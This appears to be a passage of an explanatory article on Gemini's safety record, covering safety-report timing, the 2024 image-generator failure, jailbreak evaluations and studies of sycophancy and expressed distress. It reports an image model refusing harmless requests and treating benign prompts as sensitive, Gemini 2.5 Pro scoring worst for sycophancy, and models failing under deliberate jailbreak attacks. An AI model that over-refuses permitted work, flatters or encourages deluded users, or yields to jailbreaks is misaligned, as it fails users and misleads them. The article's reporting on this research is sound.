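|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025, as an experimental model | 16 April 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 to selected partners, 13 October to everyone | 13 October 2026 |
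| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 to selected cybersecurity defenders | Not in Google DeepMind's index when it listed cards up to 5 November |

Google DeepMind published its report on Gemini 3 Pro's dangerous abilities in the same month as the model. A reader commenting on the newsletter thezvi welcomed the faster publication but was disappointed that Google still hadn't named its outside testers. These reports don't always come out as promptly as the model cards. When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.7 Flash, it said that the Frontier Safety Framework report would follow "shortly".

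Gemini 4 fits Bankston's second explanation. Google published the Argon card on the day it opened the model to everyone, a release announced in Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It also published a post on its safety work that day, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Selected partners had already had access to the model for two weeks. For Carbon, Google planned to collect feedback and adjust its protections before a broad release, according to Franzen's *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026).

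Waiting to report safety results is easier to defend when only a few vetted partners can use a model than it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the public could already use. The labels "experimental" and "preview" may have accurately described Google's plans for the model, but they didn't change the responses it might give users.

### The image generator

Gemini's best-known safety failure came from Google's attempt to prevent bias. In February 2024 Google let users of its newly renamed chatbot create pictures of people. Within weeks, users were sharing its pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers and America's founding fathers as people of various races. Some also found that it refused requests to draw white people. Google suspended Gemini's ability to create pictures of people on 22 February.

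Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president who oversaw Google Search, explained the failure on Google's blog the next day. The feature used Imagen 2, a separate image model. Google had tuned it to show a range of people because users around the world might ask for a picture of football players or someone walking a dog. Raghavan said the tuning hadn't accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and treated some harmless prompts as sensitive.

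The first error came from applying a goal for a large set of pictures to each individual picture. If a thousand people ask for a doctor and the generator always draws a white man, the results are biased even though no individual picture is wrong. Varying the people fixes that. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 has a historical context, so the same variation makes the picture inaccurate. The mistake would have raised the score on a test that measured how varied the people were across many pictures.

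Google's published bias scores did not indicate problems with generated images of people. Gemini 1.0 averaged close to zero on its main bias test, but that test used multiple-choice text questions and did not involve Imagen or requests to draw people.

DeepMind's Sparrow researchers described the underlying problem in 2022, warning of harms that appear only across many answers. Google's flawed attempt to address it did not necessarily stem from their warning, since image generators were already notorious for drawing doctors as men and Google had wanted to avoid such stereotypes for years. Raghavan cited earlier problems with image generation and did not cite DeepMind's research.

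Outsiders couldn't tell which part of the product had caused the failure. The cause could have been the image model's training, or the chatbot could have added words such as "diverse" to users' requests before passing them to the image model, as some users suspected. Raghavan's word "tuning" could mean either.

### Attacks and long conversations

Google DeepMind named jailbreaks and possible deterioration over many turns of conversation as the two main risks for Gemini 3 Pro, and called jailbreaks "still an open research problem". The model card reports five scores, none of them specifically for either risk, but independent researchers have tested for both.

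In January 2026 Xingjun Ma and colleagues published a safety evaluation of six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They combined standard safety benchmarks with deliberate attacks, prompts in several languages and checks against regulations. The models did well on the standard benchmarks, but all were highly vulnerable to attack, with safety rates below 6% in the worst case. This agrees with Google DeepMind's own warning about jailbreaks. It also shows that a good score on fixed prompts is weak evidence that a model can withstand a determined attacker, who may need to succeed only once.

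Spiral-Bench tests for failures that develop over a conversation. One model plays a trusting user with increasingly strange ideas, the chatbot under test talks to it for 20 turns, and a third model judges whether the chatbot flattered the user or encouraged delusions. The reader on thezvi described Gemini 3's results as middling and perhaps a little better than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had received the highest possible score for sycophancy. Google DeepMind's tone score improved between the two models, but it measures whether refusals sound objective, so a chatbot could do well on it and still agree with a deluded user.

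Tone scores would also miss the distress that Gemini sometimes expresses when it fails at a task. In *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), Anna Soligo, Vladimir Mikulik and William Saunders gave models from several families difficult or impossible problems and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A judge model scored the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. By the eighth turn, more than 70% of conversations with Gemma 27B, one of Google's open models, had reached 5 or higher. For models outside the Gemma and Gemini families, the share was below 1%.

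The researchers could compare Gemma before and after post-training because Google publishes both versions. The pre-trained versions of Gemma, Qwen and Olmo expressed similar amounts of distress. Post-training reduced it in Qwen and Olmo but increased it in Gemma, so the researchers attributed the difference to Google's post-training.

Google DeepMind's own experiments on Gemini 3 Flash suggested that pre-training contributed, as well as the SFT prompts. Gemma and Gemini are different models, so both findings may be correct. Outsiders can't repeat the Gemma comparison on Gemini because Google doesn't release Gemini's pre-trained weights.

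Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders also found that training Gemma on just 280 pairs of calm and distressed replies cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, without a measurable loss of ability. If a future Gemini takes criticism calmly, Google might have used this method, chosen different SFT prompts or changed something in pre-training for an unrelated reason. Users would find it hard to tell which, because the model's replies to repeated criticism would be much the same in each case.
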